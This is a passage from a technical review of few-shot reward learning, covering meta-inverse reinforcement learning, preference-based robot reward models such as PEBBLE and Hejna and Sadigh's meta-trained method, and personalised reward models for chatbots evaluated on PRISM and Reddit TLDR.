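*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu et al., 2019) also uses the adversarial method, but without MAML's inner loop. In its system, PEMIRL, one network maps a single demonstration to a few numbers, m, that describe the task. The reward network takes m as an extra input, so PEMIRL adapts to a new task by computing m, without changing any weights.

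MandRIL needs demonstrations labelled by task, because it divides each task's demonstrations into support and query sets. PEMIRL learns from an unlabelled mixture, but its reward network could learn one average reward regardless of m. PEMIRL's training objective therefore includes a term for the mutual information between m and behaviour, which is high when m can be inferred from the behaviour that the reward produces. In a maze test, leaving out this term lowered the average return from −14.1 to −39.2.

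Arora and colleagues handle unlabelled demonstrations by clustering them and learning one reward per cluster. They simulated two techniques workers use to sort onions, rolling them on the table and picking them up to inspect them. Clustering can separate the two techniques, but it does not prepare a model to learn a third quickly.

When Yu and colleagues gave PEMIRL one demonstration of a new goal in the maze, its policy did about as well as imitation learning. The reward became useful when they changed the environment after the demonstration. In one test they moved the maze's barrier to the other side, and in another they disabled two legs of the simulated ant. They then trained a new policy on the inferred reward:

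| Policy | Maze with moved barrier | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Best imitation policy | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| New policy, reward learned without m | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy, PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

The imitation policies still steered towards the side where the opening had been. With PEMIRL's reward, the new policy went around the barrier, although on the ant it achieved less than half of the expert's return. Like the direction tasks of 2017, the ant test was easy because there were only two directions.

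Inferring the reward took one demonstration, but training the new policy took 5.4 million simulated steps in the maze and 18 million for the ant, compared with 4 million and 15 million using the true reward. Few-shot reward learning therefore saves human effort but does not reduce the amount of reinforcement learning needed.

### Learning from examples of success

Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, used five pictures of the finished task, such as a fork lying to the right of a plate, instead of a full demonstration. Their reward model is a classifier that estimates the probability that a camera image shows success.

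Xie and colleagues trained the classifier with a version of MAML whose inner loop uses only successes. In ordinary training, a classifier given only successes can lower its loss by labelling everything a success. Here the query set also contains failures, so the outer loop penalises any initialisation that the inner step turns into such a classifier. Failures are needed only during meta-training. For arranging objects, they used 122 training tasks with about 25 successes and 45 failures each, drawn from 5,490 different images.

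On a real robot arm with unseen objects, the classifier worked better on average than measuring the distance between the current image and the example images. About half of the failures on single tasks came from the robot's planner or its video predictions, and the rest came from the classifier. *Visual Foresight* (2018) describes how the planner uses such a classifier. A video model predicts the camera image after a series of actions, and the classifier estimates whether that image shows success.

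In a first-person video game, a policy trained on the classifier reached the right object in 77.8% of 45 trials, compared with 44% for the best distance measure. In a simulated rope-shaping task, the median distance from the target shape was 0.27 with the classifier as the reward, 0.54 with pixel distance and 0.16 with the true distance.

On most of the rope tasks that went badly, reinforcement learning had raised the classifier's output, but the policy had done so by finding shapes that the classifier wrongly accepted. To reduce such errors, Xie and colleagues gave no reward unless the predicted probability of success exceeded a threshold, but some errors remained. Pictures of the outcome also can't show how the robot should reach it. For instance, they could teach a robot to reach the table, but not to stay off the grass on the way.

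### Later work

Several later methods build on latent variables instead of MAML. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses them because this approach can learn from data collected with other policies. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends PEMIRL to large populations, such as taxi drivers who prefer different trips. Tracking every interaction between drivers would take too much computation, so each simulated driver responds to the distribution of the whole population. In tests with real data on passenger demand, using the method to set fares raised drivers' average profit.

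These methods have a practical weakness, because they need access to the environment of every training task to plan or practise there. For example, recordings of robots cleaning many homes may exist, but the homes can't be recreated for training. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) presents a method that needs only the recordings and the new task's environment. One network takes a demonstration and predicts whether an action fits the task. Another estimates how many steps the robot is from demonstrated behaviour, and this estimate is used to reward the policy for returning to it.

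On nine navigation and manipulation tasks, the method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average. An imitation policy that took a demonstration as input reached 40.7%, and PEMIRL reached 11.0%. Liu and Zhang attribute PEMIRL's result to the amount of training that meta-learning requires, since all methods had the same training budget and had to learn only one new task. Meta-learning would compare better if the same meta-training served many new tasks. Liu and Zhang did not test MandRIL. More demonstrations helped up to a point. With 200 demonstrations, three simpler methods averaged 70% on five tasks, compared with 85% for the new method. In block stacking, using four related tasks worked better than using two, but eight worked no better than four.

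More fundamentally, inverse reinforcement learning has to assume how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews proofs that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish what people want from how they plan. When actions are continuous, a tiny error in the assumed planning can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. MandRIL assumes that every demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model. Xu and colleagues used computer-generated experts in the game world, so that experiment could not show what happens when real people don't follow the model.

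Schwarzer and colleagues avoid the assumption by training on tasks with known rewards. One network turns several examples of behaviour into a vector, and a second uses that vector to predict the reward of any state. The method uses no inner loop and no model of the demonstrator. The behaviour can be clumsy, or even a gesture, as long as the training data contain the same kind of behaviour. With enough data, the predictions become as accurate as the information in the behaviour allows, and experiments with a simulated robot arm came close to this limit.

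The drawback is that the rewards of the training tasks must be supplied, which MandRIL doesn't require. Where those rewards are available, MAML could use them too, by comparing the adapted reward with the true one in the outer loop. This could train an initialisation that partly corrects for a wrong model of the demonstrator.

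## Learning robot rewards from a few comparisons

As far as they knew, Hejna and Sadigh were the first to meta-train a reward model on preference comparisons. They wanted a person to be able to teach a robot arm a new task by judging about a hundred pairs of short clips. PEBBLE, the method they set out to improve on, used up to 50,000 judgements for a single task, which a program had to supply.

### PEBBLE, which uses no earlier tasks

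*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) modified the method of Christiano and colleagues, whose training algorithm learns only from the policy's latest attempts. It used soft actor-critic instead, which stores every step the robot takes and keeps learning from it. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step after each update. On a simulated four-legged robot, this relabelling improved performance considerably.

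An untrained robot moves at random, so a person has little basis for comparing two clips of it. PEBBLE therefore lets the robot explore for 10,000 steps before a person compares any clips. During this phase, the reward is the logarithm of the distance between the robot's state and one of its nearest neighbours among the stored states, so the policy gets the most reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

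With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched a policy trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. Robot arm tasks were harder, with budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons across six Meta-World tasks. Lee and colleagues also answered questions themselves to teach behaviours that had no ready-made reward function. They used 50 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip and 200 to teach the four-legged robot to wave a front leg. Some behaviours therefore needed only a few comparisons even without meta-training, which left the most room for improvement on arm tasks.

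### Meta-training on clips

Hejna and Sadigh's reward model takes the robot's state and action at one time step and outputs a reward between −1 and 1. The Bradley–Terry loss uses the sum of these rewards over each clip, which is usually 25 steps long. If the preferred clip averages only 0.04 more reward per step, the sums differ by 1 and the predicted probability of that preference is 73%.

A comparison doesn't show which of the 25 steps decided it. The loss pushes up the reward of every step in the preferred clip equally and pushes down the reward of every step in the rejected one. If the better clip shows the arm closing a window with its elbow raised, the raised elbow gets as much credit as closing the window. A model that starts from random weights needs many comparisons to separate the two. Meta-training can help because the reward in earlier tasks usually depended on the object's position.

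Meta-training is full MAML with one inner step. The published formula uses the same comparisons in the inner and outer loops, which would favour memorisation, but the appendix lists a support set of 32 comparisons and a query set of 32. It doesn't specify whether the two sets can overlap. Overlap would hardly matter, though, because two independent draws of 32 from the 6,000 comparisons per reward function would share a comparison only about one time in six.

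Each round uses four reward functions. The outer loop also learns the inner step size, as in MAML++. Hejna and Sadigh meta-train three reward models because the next stage depends on where the models disagree. Each model has about 143,000 weights.

Using MAML rather than related methods that need less computation may not matter much here. *Comparison of Various Meta-Learning Paradigms in Few-Shot Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kapnadak, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), a student project, rebuilt this stage with MAML, Reptile and a version of MAML with several inner steps. All three predicted comparisons about equally well, but the project did not train a policy.

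### Asking, resetting and adapting

For a new task, the robot starts with an untrained policy and the three meta-trained reward models. When the task is closing a window, training goes as follows:

1. The policy acts in the simulator for 5,000 steps, and the software stores them.
2. The software draws pairs of clips from the stored experience and selects eight on which the three reward models disagree most. In the first session it picks pairs at random.
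3. A person, or a program standing in for one, chooses the better clip in each pair.
4. Each reward model returns to its meta-trained weights and adapts to all the answers collected so far. It takes at most 40 gradient steps and stops once it reproduces 95% of the answers. If 40 steps are not enough, a standard optimiser, Adam, continues the training.
5. Soft actor-critic goes on training the policy, using rewards from the newly adapted models for old and new experience alike.

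After 25 such sessions the person has made 200 comparisons, and the questions stop. The policy continues to train on the final reward.

Disagreement is the standard deviation of the three models' predicted probabilities. If the models give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for one pair and 0.5 each for another, the average is 0.5 for both pairs, but the standard deviation is 0.33 for the first and zero for the second. Any answer about the first pair will contradict at least one model. For the second pair, all three models rate the clips as equally good, so the answer would probably be random. Lee and colleagues mostly used a simpler rule that picks pairs with a predicted probability near 0.5, which doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

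The benefit of choosing pairs carefully varies by task. Lee and colleagues found that both rules beat random choice on the four-legged robot and on the harder arm tasks, but made little difference on simpler ones. Hejna and Sadigh found that choosing by disagreement helped most with opening a drawer and made no difference in some other tasks.

Step 4 resets the model because the questions change as the policy improves. Early clips show the arm missing the window, and later ones show it pushing the window part of the way. Without the reset, the model would start each session already fitted to the early clips, and MAML has prepared only the initialisation for fast adaptation. Adaptation here still differs a good deal from meta-training, which optimised the initialisation for one step on 32 comparisons. Some tasks end with 40 steps, and perhaps many more by Adam, on over a thousand comparisons,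 and by then the initialisation probably matters less.

### Twenty times fewer comparisons

The arm experiments used the collection of 1.5 million artificial comparisons described earlier. A program also judged the clips for six new tasks. Hejna and Sadigh gave PEBBLE the same number of comparisons in one test and 20 times as many in another:

| New task | Comparisons with meta-training | Larger budget for PEBBLE |
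|---|---|---|
| Closing a window | 200 | 4,000 |
| Closing a door | 200 | 4,000 |
| Unlocking a door | 500 | 10,000 |
| Pressing a button | 500 | 10,000 |
| Opening a drawer | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 2,500 | 50,000 |

With meta-training, the arm succeeded nearly 100% of the time on almost all the tasks, and it matched a policy trained on the true reward on every task except pressing the button. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the smaller budget and needed the larger one to roughly match the meta-trained models. Halving the number of comparisons barely hurt the meta-trained models on the window, lock and sweeping tasks, so the smallest budget that worked was about 100. However, 1,000 comparisons for the drawer task is still a lot to ask of a person.

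The new tasks were fairly similar to the training tasks. Kapnadak and colleagues, who generated their data with Hejna and Sadigh's code, list ten training tasks that include opening a door, opening a window, closing a drawer and sweeping. Hejna and Sadigh changed the benchmark's standard set slightly, but if their ten were similar, several of the new tasks were training tasks in reverse. This is a reasonable test, since a robot's tasks will often be related, but it doesn't show how well the method would work with an unfamiliar object. Hejna and Sadigh expect that training from scratch would work better than adaptation if a new task were very different.

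Whether meta-training is worth its 1.5 million labels depends on who provides them. Over the six tasks, the meta-trained method used 4,900 comparisons and PEBBLE used 98,000, a saving of about 15,500 per task. If people had to label the training comparisons too, it would take nearly 100 new tasks to save as many labels as meta-training used. A program can label them with almost no effort, but only because the benchmark comes with a reward function and a working controller for each of the ten kinds of task. A company with a new household robot would have to produce these first, and avoiding that sort of work is the main reason to learn rewards from people. The method makes most sense for a robot that can already do many things and has to keep learning more.

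Hejna and Sadigh also tested a baseline called Init, which starts from the same meta-trained weights but never resets to them, and instead continues training with Adam after each session, as PEBBLE does. Init generally did better than PEBBLE and worse than the full method, so both the pretraining and the repeated resets contributed. The experiments had no baseline that combined joint training with the same resets, so they show that data from earlier tasks help, but not that MAML is the best way to use those data.

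### Running speeds and a real arm

In a second experiment, the simulated cheetah had to run at 1.5 metres per second. The reward model, meta-trained on ten other speeds, needed about 100 comparisons, whether the program answered three, five or ten per session. PEBBLE fell far short even with 1,000.

This gap probably overstates the benefit of meta-training. Hejna and Sadigh ran PEBBLE without its exploration phase in all their experiments. They argue that exploration helps little with robot arms, because random movement seldom leads to grasping anything, but acknowledge that it helps with running. The new task was also easy for a meta-trained model, since the training speeds included 1.25 and 1.75 and only one number was unknown. Init did almost as well as the full method here, so the resets mattered less than they did for the arm.

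The cheetah experiment also shows an advantage of comparisons over the examples of success used by Xie and colleagues. Hejna and Sadigh compared their method with recursive classification of examples, which trains a policy directly from successful states. Given 200 states from an expert runner, recursive classification learned more slowly than their method did from 200 comparisons, and its policy never ran as well. Expert states are hard to get before anyone has solved the task, so they also tried taking random states and changing only the recorded speed to 1.5. Performance then collapsed, presumably because the joint positions no longer matched the speed. Comparisons avoid this problem because a person can judge which of two clips is closer to the right speed without knowing where any joint should be.

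For the real arm, a Franka Panda, they trained both the reward models and the policies in simulation and then transferred the policies to the robot. A program made 200 comparisons for each reaching task and 2,000 for each pushing task. Hejna and Sadigh measured how far the hand or the block ended up from its goal:

| Task | Meta-trained reward | PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
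| Reaching, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Pushing a block, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Pushing a block, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

The meta-trained reward was better each time, but the distances are large. Hejna and Sadigh define success as ending within 2.5 cm of the goal for reaching and within 5 cm for pushing, and none of the averages meets that standard. Some of the error comes from moving out of simulation and from the cameras that locate the block, rather than from the learned reward. For the first pushing goal, the standard deviation was 17.5 cm, nearly as large as the average.

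### People as judges

One experienced user compared behaviors in four simulated tasks, making 36 comparisons per policy for moving a point to a goal, 48 for reaching with a two-jointed arm, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. The user trained four policies at once, two with each method, so closing the door took 400 comparisons. These took about an hour, or nine seconds each including waiting. At that pace, sweeping would take six hours of comparisons with meta-training and 125 hours with PEBBLE's budget of 50,000.

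The pairs that looked identical to people might differ only slightly in the angle of a joint, which is enough to make three networks disagree. When the user skipped such a pair, Hejna and Sadigh counted the skip against the budget. In the window and door tasks, they chose half of the pairs at random. They also let the policy train for longer between sessions so that its behaviour had time to change.

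In those two tasks, the user skipped fewer pairs and made fewer mistakes with the meta-trained models than with PEBBLE. One of the last window questions with meta-training showed a closed window and an open one, while PEBBLE's showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. The meta-trained reward moves the arm towards the object early on, so the clips soon show something worth judging. Meta-training therefore improved the user's answers as well as reducing the number needed, but tests that use a program as the judge cannot measure the improvement in answers.

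With human answers, PEBBLE failed completely at closing the window but made some progress with the door. Hejna and Sadigh think this is because the arm can close a door by slamming into it. Their training tasks had favoured grasping an object before moving it, so the meta-trained reward still encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first. They cite this as a case where pretraining constrained the reward model too much. In principle the user could correct it by preferring clips in which the arm slams into the door, but the policy has to produce such clips first, and a reward that steers the arm to the handle makes them rarer.

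In the four-person test described earlier, each person taught the two-jointed arm once with each method, and the meta-trained reward model gave a better policy for all four. With so few people, the 75% accuracy below which results worsened is a very rough threshold. Accuracy also depends on the questions as much as on the judge. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same person would choose correctly 95% of the time when the true rewards differ by 3 and only 62% when they differ by 0.5. Asking about the closest pairs therefore lowers even a careful judge's accuracy towards the threshold.

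The researchers set the goal that all these users pursued, so any disagreement with the true reward counted as an error. The tests don't show whether the method can learn a person's own preferences.

### Searching among tasks without changing weights

*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022), published a month before Hejna and Sadigh's paper, presents a method that needs only ten comparisons, even when some of the answers are wrong. The method trains one policy for all the old tasks, with a vector of five numbers, z, as an extra input that specifies the task. A scoring network, trained on known rewards with the Bradley–Terry loss, also takes z and predicts which of two clips someone with that task would prefer. Neither network changes on a new task. The software draws a set of candidate vectors, asks for ten comparisons,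 and picks the vector for which the scoring network's predictions contradict the fewest answers. The policy can then act without further reinforcement learning.

If every answer were correct, the software could discard a candidate after a single contradiction, and ten questions could distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidates. But Ren and colleagues allow for up to two wrong answers in ten, so each candidate is compatible with 56 of the 1,024 possible answer patterns: one with no errors, 10 with one error and 45 with two. Since 1,024 / 56 is about 18.3, the software works with only 18 candidates.

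To choose questions, the software weights each candidate by the number of ways the remaining answers could turn out that would leave it contradicting at most two answers in total. With five questions left, a candidate that has contradicted no answers has a weight of 1 + 5 + 10 = 16. After one contradiction the weight is 6, after two it is 1, and after three it is 0. The software picks the pair of clips that splits the total weight most evenly, so that either answer removes about half. This measure, called Berlekamp's volume, comes from the theory of guessing games in which the other player may lie.

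Ren and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to run in a given direction, at a given speed or to a given place. When a program gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, their method clearly beat a version that discarded candidates after one contradiction. With perfect answers, the two did equally well. Both also beat a network that read the comparisons and predicted z directly. A 20% error rate was a severe test, because about a third of all sets of ten answers would contain more than two errors. The human judge in their final experiment erred on only 6.2% of comparisons, but had the help of a simple two-dimensional drawing of the robot's path and target direction.

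Hejna and Sadigh argued that adapting a policy would probably need more comparisons than adapting a reward model. Ten comparisons is far fewer than the 100 they needed for the cheetah, so the argument doesn't hold for narrow families of tasks like these, although nobody ran the two methods side by side. The search needs few comparisons because the policy was already trained on everything it might have to do. Two of the three tasks with human answers had only two possible goals, forwards and backwards, which one reliable answer would settle. Adapting a reward model's weights takes more comparisons and a new policy, but it can teach an arm to open its first drawer, which choosing among 18 vectors taken from the training tasks can't do.

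*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Adaptation from Human Feedback via Preference-Order-Preserving Task Embedding* develops the same idea. It trains an encoder that maps each task to a point in a space whose geometry preserves the order of preferences, which makes it easier to infer a new task from comparisons. It also trains a decoder that turns each point into a policy.

### Labels from vision-language models

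Since 2025, researchers have often tried to reduce human labeling by having a model trained on images and text make some or all of the comparisons, instead of pretraining the reward model on earlier tasks.

*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model that measures how well an image matches a description such as "open the door". The model scores every frame of two clips and labels the clip with the higher total as better. These labels are easy to produce but often wrong, so the method compares each one with the reward model's prediction. It keeps the label if the two roughly agree, reverses it if they strongly disagree, and sends the cases in between to a more reliable source, either a person or a large vision-language model. It also uses the answers from that source to fine-tune the small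 model.

On Meta-World arm tasks, this matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer comparisons by the reliable judge. Reusing the fine-tuned small model on related tasks raised the total saving to between 75% and 90%. *Preference VLM* (2025) reports matching PEBBLE on five arm tasks with half the comparisons. Meta-training saved 95%, but the test tasks and the versions of PEBBLE differ. The newer methods also don't need 250 known reward functions to start with, which will matter more to many teams than saving a few per cent more comparisons.

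Other methods need no human labels. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *VLP*, train a vision-language model to predict preferences from a written instruction, using pairs of clips whose order follows from how the researchers built the dataset. The model then labels comparisons for tasks and instructions it was not trained on. Like meta-training, VLP learns from many tasks, but it uses a written instruction instead of a support set. A general-purpose vision-language model can also label comparisons, but each one takes computation. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) counts two model calls per comparison for RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that has the model describe two images before choosing between them. At that rate, the 2,500 comparisons for sweeping would take 5,000 calls.

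*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) still uses human feedback but has no reward network. Instead, a language model reads the task description and the simulator's code and writes several candidate reward functions as programs. People give feedback on videos of the resulting behaviour, and the language model uses it to write better reward functions.

Most of these methods need a goal that someone can put into words, such as "close the drawer." But people often have preferences about how a robot moves that they notice only when they see it move. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) starts with a reward model that already works for the task and adapts it to a person's preferred style. In one test, the robot could already close a drawer, and the new preference was that it should do so from the right. After ordinary fine-tuning on 200 comparisons, the reward model gave high rewards only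 in a narrow region to the right of the drawer. A policy trained on it avoided the left side, as intended, but might push the table instead of the drawer.

Marta and colleagues therefore freeze the original reward model and train only a low-rank adapter, often with fewer than 100 comparisons. On the drawer task, the combined reward for closing the drawer and doing it in the right style was on average 19% higher than with the methods they compared against. They also taught a real four-legged robot to stay on one side of the person it was following, and a real robot arm to close a drawer slowly. A program answered the comparisons for both robots, and the researchers noticed no difference when they gave the answers themselves.

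## Adapting a language model's reward to one person

A chatbot may need a different reward for each user, because two people can ask the same question and want different answers. Meta Reward Modeling, published by Cai and colleagues in January 2026, applies MAML to this problem and predicts people's choices slightly better than joint training does. Competing methods don't use a MAML-style inner loop. They learn a person's preferences from examples in the prompt, from a short vector, or by fitting a few weights.

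### About ten comparisons per person

PRISM, the main public dataset for this problem, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes how the data were collected. Participants first filled in a survey and wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave. They then talked to language models. In the opening turn of a conversation, each participant rated responses from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two responses at each later turn.

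This is a lot of work for a participant, and it produces little data. *PEBS* (2026) reports 26,876 comparisons from 1,391 people, or about 19 each, and *EXACT* (2026) notes that some people supplied only about ten. After researchers set half aside for testing, about ten per person remain to learn from. The number depends on how they turn ratings into pairs. Four rated responses make six pairs, but those pairs share responses, and *P-GenRM* (2026) drops pairs whose ratings differ by less than 10%.

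*PEARL* (2026) finds no other public dataset in which the same people rate several models' responses to one prompt and also describe their preferences. It reports that people's average ratings had a standard deviation of 11.5 points, which it interprets as substantial disagreement. But much of that spread may come from some people rating more generously than others. Someone who gives most answers 80 and someone who gives most answers 60 can still rank them identically, and comparing answers within each person's ratings removes this difference.

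In Reddit TLDR, the other common dataset, only 40 annotators each judged thousands of pairs of summaries, but a summary leaves less room for taste than a conversation does. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that the five most prolific annotators each agreed with the majority verdict on 81% to 87% of pairs. Dong and colleagues doubt that people repeat their own judgements more than 90% of the time. If they are right, personalisation could gain at most three to nine percentage points for these annotators over a shared model that perfectly reproduced the majority verdict.

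Pooling people's preferences does the most harm to those with unusual taste. In a simulated population of eight users, Dong and colleagues found one who agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. A shared model that learned the majority's taste perfectly would predict this user's preferences less accurately than a coin toss. Average accuracy would barely reflect this, since it would still be 83% if the model agreed with the other seven users 90% of the time.

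### Two weights for each person

Meta Reward Modeling assumes that people weigh the same few qualities differently. The reward of response y to prompt x for person i is

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁φ₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂φ₂(x, y)

where φ₁ and φ₂ are base reward functions that everyone shares, and wᵢ₁ and wᵢ₂ are the person's own weights. The base functions are small networks. They read an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and response, from an existing reward model called Skywork-Reward.

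The inner loop takes a single gradient step from shared starting weights and changes only the two weights on the base functions. The outer loop updates the starting weights and the base functions. This resembles ANIL, which also adapts only the last layer, but here that layer has only two weights. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number leaves every ranking unchanged, so the model can rank responses differently for two people only if their weight vectors point in different directions.

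Suppose that φ₁ measures brevity and φ₂ measures thoroughness, although learned base functions have no such labels. Both weights start at 0.5. A new user prefers a response that scores 2 higher on brevity and 1 lower on thoroughness than the alternative. The model had given this preference a probability of 62%. With a step size of 1, the update changes the weights to 1.26 and 0.12. In the next pair, the shorter response scores 1 higher on brevity and 2 lower on thoroughness. The update raises the model's probability that the user prefers it from 38% to 73%.

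The PRISM experiments used a step size of 0.001. In this example, a step that small would move the weights to 0.5008 and 0.4996 and leave the second probability at 38%. Cai and colleagues list Adam as the optimiser for the inner loop, but that makes little difference, since Adam's first step moves each weight by about the step size regardless of the gradient's size. Meta-training could compensate by learning two large base functions that nearly cancel at the starting weights, so that a tiny change in either weight matters. The published results don't show whether this happened, so it is unclear how much the inner step changes the rankings on PRISM.

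The support set is also tiny, at 10% of a person's training comparisons. With ten comparisons, the inner loop adapts the model on one and the outer loop evaluates the adapted model on the other nine. When the model adapts to a new person with ten comparisons, it uses all ten.

### Extra weight for badly served people

Ordinary MAML adds up the query losses of all the people in a round, so the outer loop can do well by serving the majority. Cai and colleagues instead multiply each person's query loss Lᵢ by

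σ((Lᵢ − τ) / γ)

where the threshold τ separates the people with the highest losses from the rest, and γ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. They set τ so that half of the people lie above it, and γ to 0.5. Each round uses only two people. If their losses are 0.9 and 0.5 and τ lies midway, the weights are 0.60 and 0.40, so the worse-served person's loss gets one and a half times the weight.

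In tests with eight people per round, concentrating on the worst-served tenth of people gave lower overall accuracy than concentrating on the worst-served half, without improving results for the worst-served people. This is probably because a high loss can come from unusual tastes, which the model could learn, or from careless answers, which it can't. The published formula also sums the loss over a person's comparisons instead of averaging it, so taken literally it would give extra weight to people who made more comparisons.

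### A lead of half a percentage point

Cai and colleagues split their 1,287 PRISM participants and 40 Reddit annotators into training and new users at random, 20 times over. These are the average accuracies over both halves, with 150 training comparisons for each Reddit annotator in the training half:

| Method | PRISM | Reddit TLDR |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, older version, no further training | 59.5% | 62.6% |
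| Skywork-Reward, newer version, no further training | 60.3% | 64.4% |
| Joint training | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| Group Preference Optimization | 64.2% | 68.6% |
| VPL | 64.3% | 67.8% |
| PAL | 61.5% | 66.5% |
| LoRe | 63.0% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, older embeddings | 64.9% | 69.3% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.3% | 69.7% |

The main result on PRISM is 65.3%, against 64.4% for joint training, which Cai and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 1.4%. But the two models don't appear to use the same embeddings. Cai and colleagues say that most of the competing methods use embeddings from one pretrained reward model, and they cite the older version of Skywork-Reward. Without further training, the newer version already scores 0.8 points higher on PRISM and 1.8 points higher on Reddit. A fair comparison would also need joint training on the newer embeddings, which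 they don't report.

With the older embeddings, Meta Reward Modeling scores 64.9% against 64.4% for joint training, so its lead shrinks from 0.9 points to 0.5. For new people alone, the lead is 0.7 points (64.9% against 64.2%). Joint training's overall score is slightly higher than its score for either half of the population, so one of these figures is probably a misprint. The lead is probably real because it is larger than the variation between random splits, but the paper marks only the results with newer embeddings as statistically significant.

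The baseline looks sound. *PEBS* trained a different language model, with 7 billion weights, on pooled PRISM comparisons, and it reached 64.0% on 278 people whose data it had not used.

On Reddit, the version with older embeddings scores 1.2 points higher than joint training and 0.7 points higher than the best personalised methods. The larger gain is expected because each new annotator supplies 50 comparisons for adaptation.

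### What the ablations compare

Cai and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time on PRISM, with the older embeddings:

| Version | People in training | New people | Worst tenth of new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.8% | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| Without extra weight for badly served people | 64.5% | 64.5% | 37.2% |
| One network instead of two base functions | 63.8% | 63.8% | 37.2% |
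| Without meta-learning | 63.1% | 63.1% | 36.1% |

In the ablation, removing meta-learning reduces performance the most, and Cai and colleagues conclude that the learned starting point is essential. But the version without it fits separate weights for each person, which works worse than joint training without personalisation, at about 64.3%. The ablation shows that meta-learning recovers the performance lost by fitting individual weights to a few comparisons, but it provides little evidence about whether a meta-trained model beats a shared one.

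The other rows cast just as much doubt on the method. A version that replaces the two base functions with a single network and adapts all of it is close to ordinary MAML, and it scores half a point below joint training. Without the extra weight for badly served people, the method scores only about 0.2 points above joint training. Much of its advantage therefore seems to depend on the reweighting, which would be easy to add to joint training, but nobody has tried that.

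### The worst tenth

Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of people is about 38%, well below the 50% that guessing would give. This looks like evidence of a minority whose tastes the model gets backwards. It may be mostly luck. If a model is right 65% of the time for everybody and each person has ten test comparisons, some people will still end up with three or four correct. Sorting people by their scores then collects the unlucky ones at the bottom:

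| Group of new people | Meta Reward Modeling | Luck alone, ten test comparisons each |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| Worst 20% | 43.9% | 43.7% |
| Worst 50% | 53.2% | 52.8% |

The match is very close, but it depends on the number of test comparisons per person, which Cai and colleagues don't report. The counts in *PEBS* and *EXACT* imply ten. With 25, chance alone would put accuracy in the worst tenth at about 48%, and the remaining gap would reflect real differences between people. The PRISM figures therefore can't show that the reward model consistently serves anyone badly, or that the extra weighting helps such people. The weighting raises accuracy in the worst tenth by 0.7 points, but that figure varies by nearly a point between random splits.

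### LoRe and PAL: weights without an inner loop

Meta Reward Modeling takes its weighted sum from *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025). LoRe learns the base functions and everyone's weights together by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss. For a new person, it freezes the base functions and fits only the weights. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so the weighted sum can't penalise a quality that the base functions all reward.

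LoRe doesn't split a person's data into support and query sets. It trains base functions that work well with weights fitted to all of a person's training data, whereas Meta Reward Modeling trains them to work after one step on a small part of that data. Meta Reward Modeling's ablation without meta-learning is nearly the same model as LoRe, and the two have almost identical accuracy on PRISM, 63.1% and 63.0%.

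Bose and colleagues had reported a very different result for LoRe on PRISM. They used nearly the same number of people, about four examples for each, and embeddings from Skywork-Reward:

| Method | PRISM, as reported by Bose and colleagues | PRISM, as reported by Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| VPL | 61.4% | 64.3% |
| PAL | 64.9% | 61.5% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.0% |

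LoRe leads joint training by 8.5 points in one study and trails it by 1.4 in the other. Neither paper explains the difference, which could come from how the researchers built the pairs, tuned the competing methods or divided the data. This 9.9-point difference between the studies is larger than any gap between methods in Cai and colleagues' PRISM results, so a half-point lead in a single study is not enough reason to choose a method.

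LoRe's best case is PersonalLLM, a simulated population in which each user's preferences are a weighted mixture of the scores from ten existing reward models. When the users were very diverse, LoRe predicted 93.3% of new users' choices from nine comparisons each, against 86.4% for joint training. This shows that nine comparisons can be enough when people's preferences are weighted sums of a few shared rewards. The simulation assumes that preferences have this form, so the result isn't evidence that real preferences do.

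PAL also gives each person a set of weights, but over prototypes instead of rewards. Each prototype is a point in the space of responses. PAL uses the weights to combine the prototypes into the person's ideal point, and scores a response by its distance from that point. In Bose and colleagues' PRISM experiment, PAL reached 70.8% for people in the training data but only 59.0% for new ones, which suggests that it had memorised individuals.

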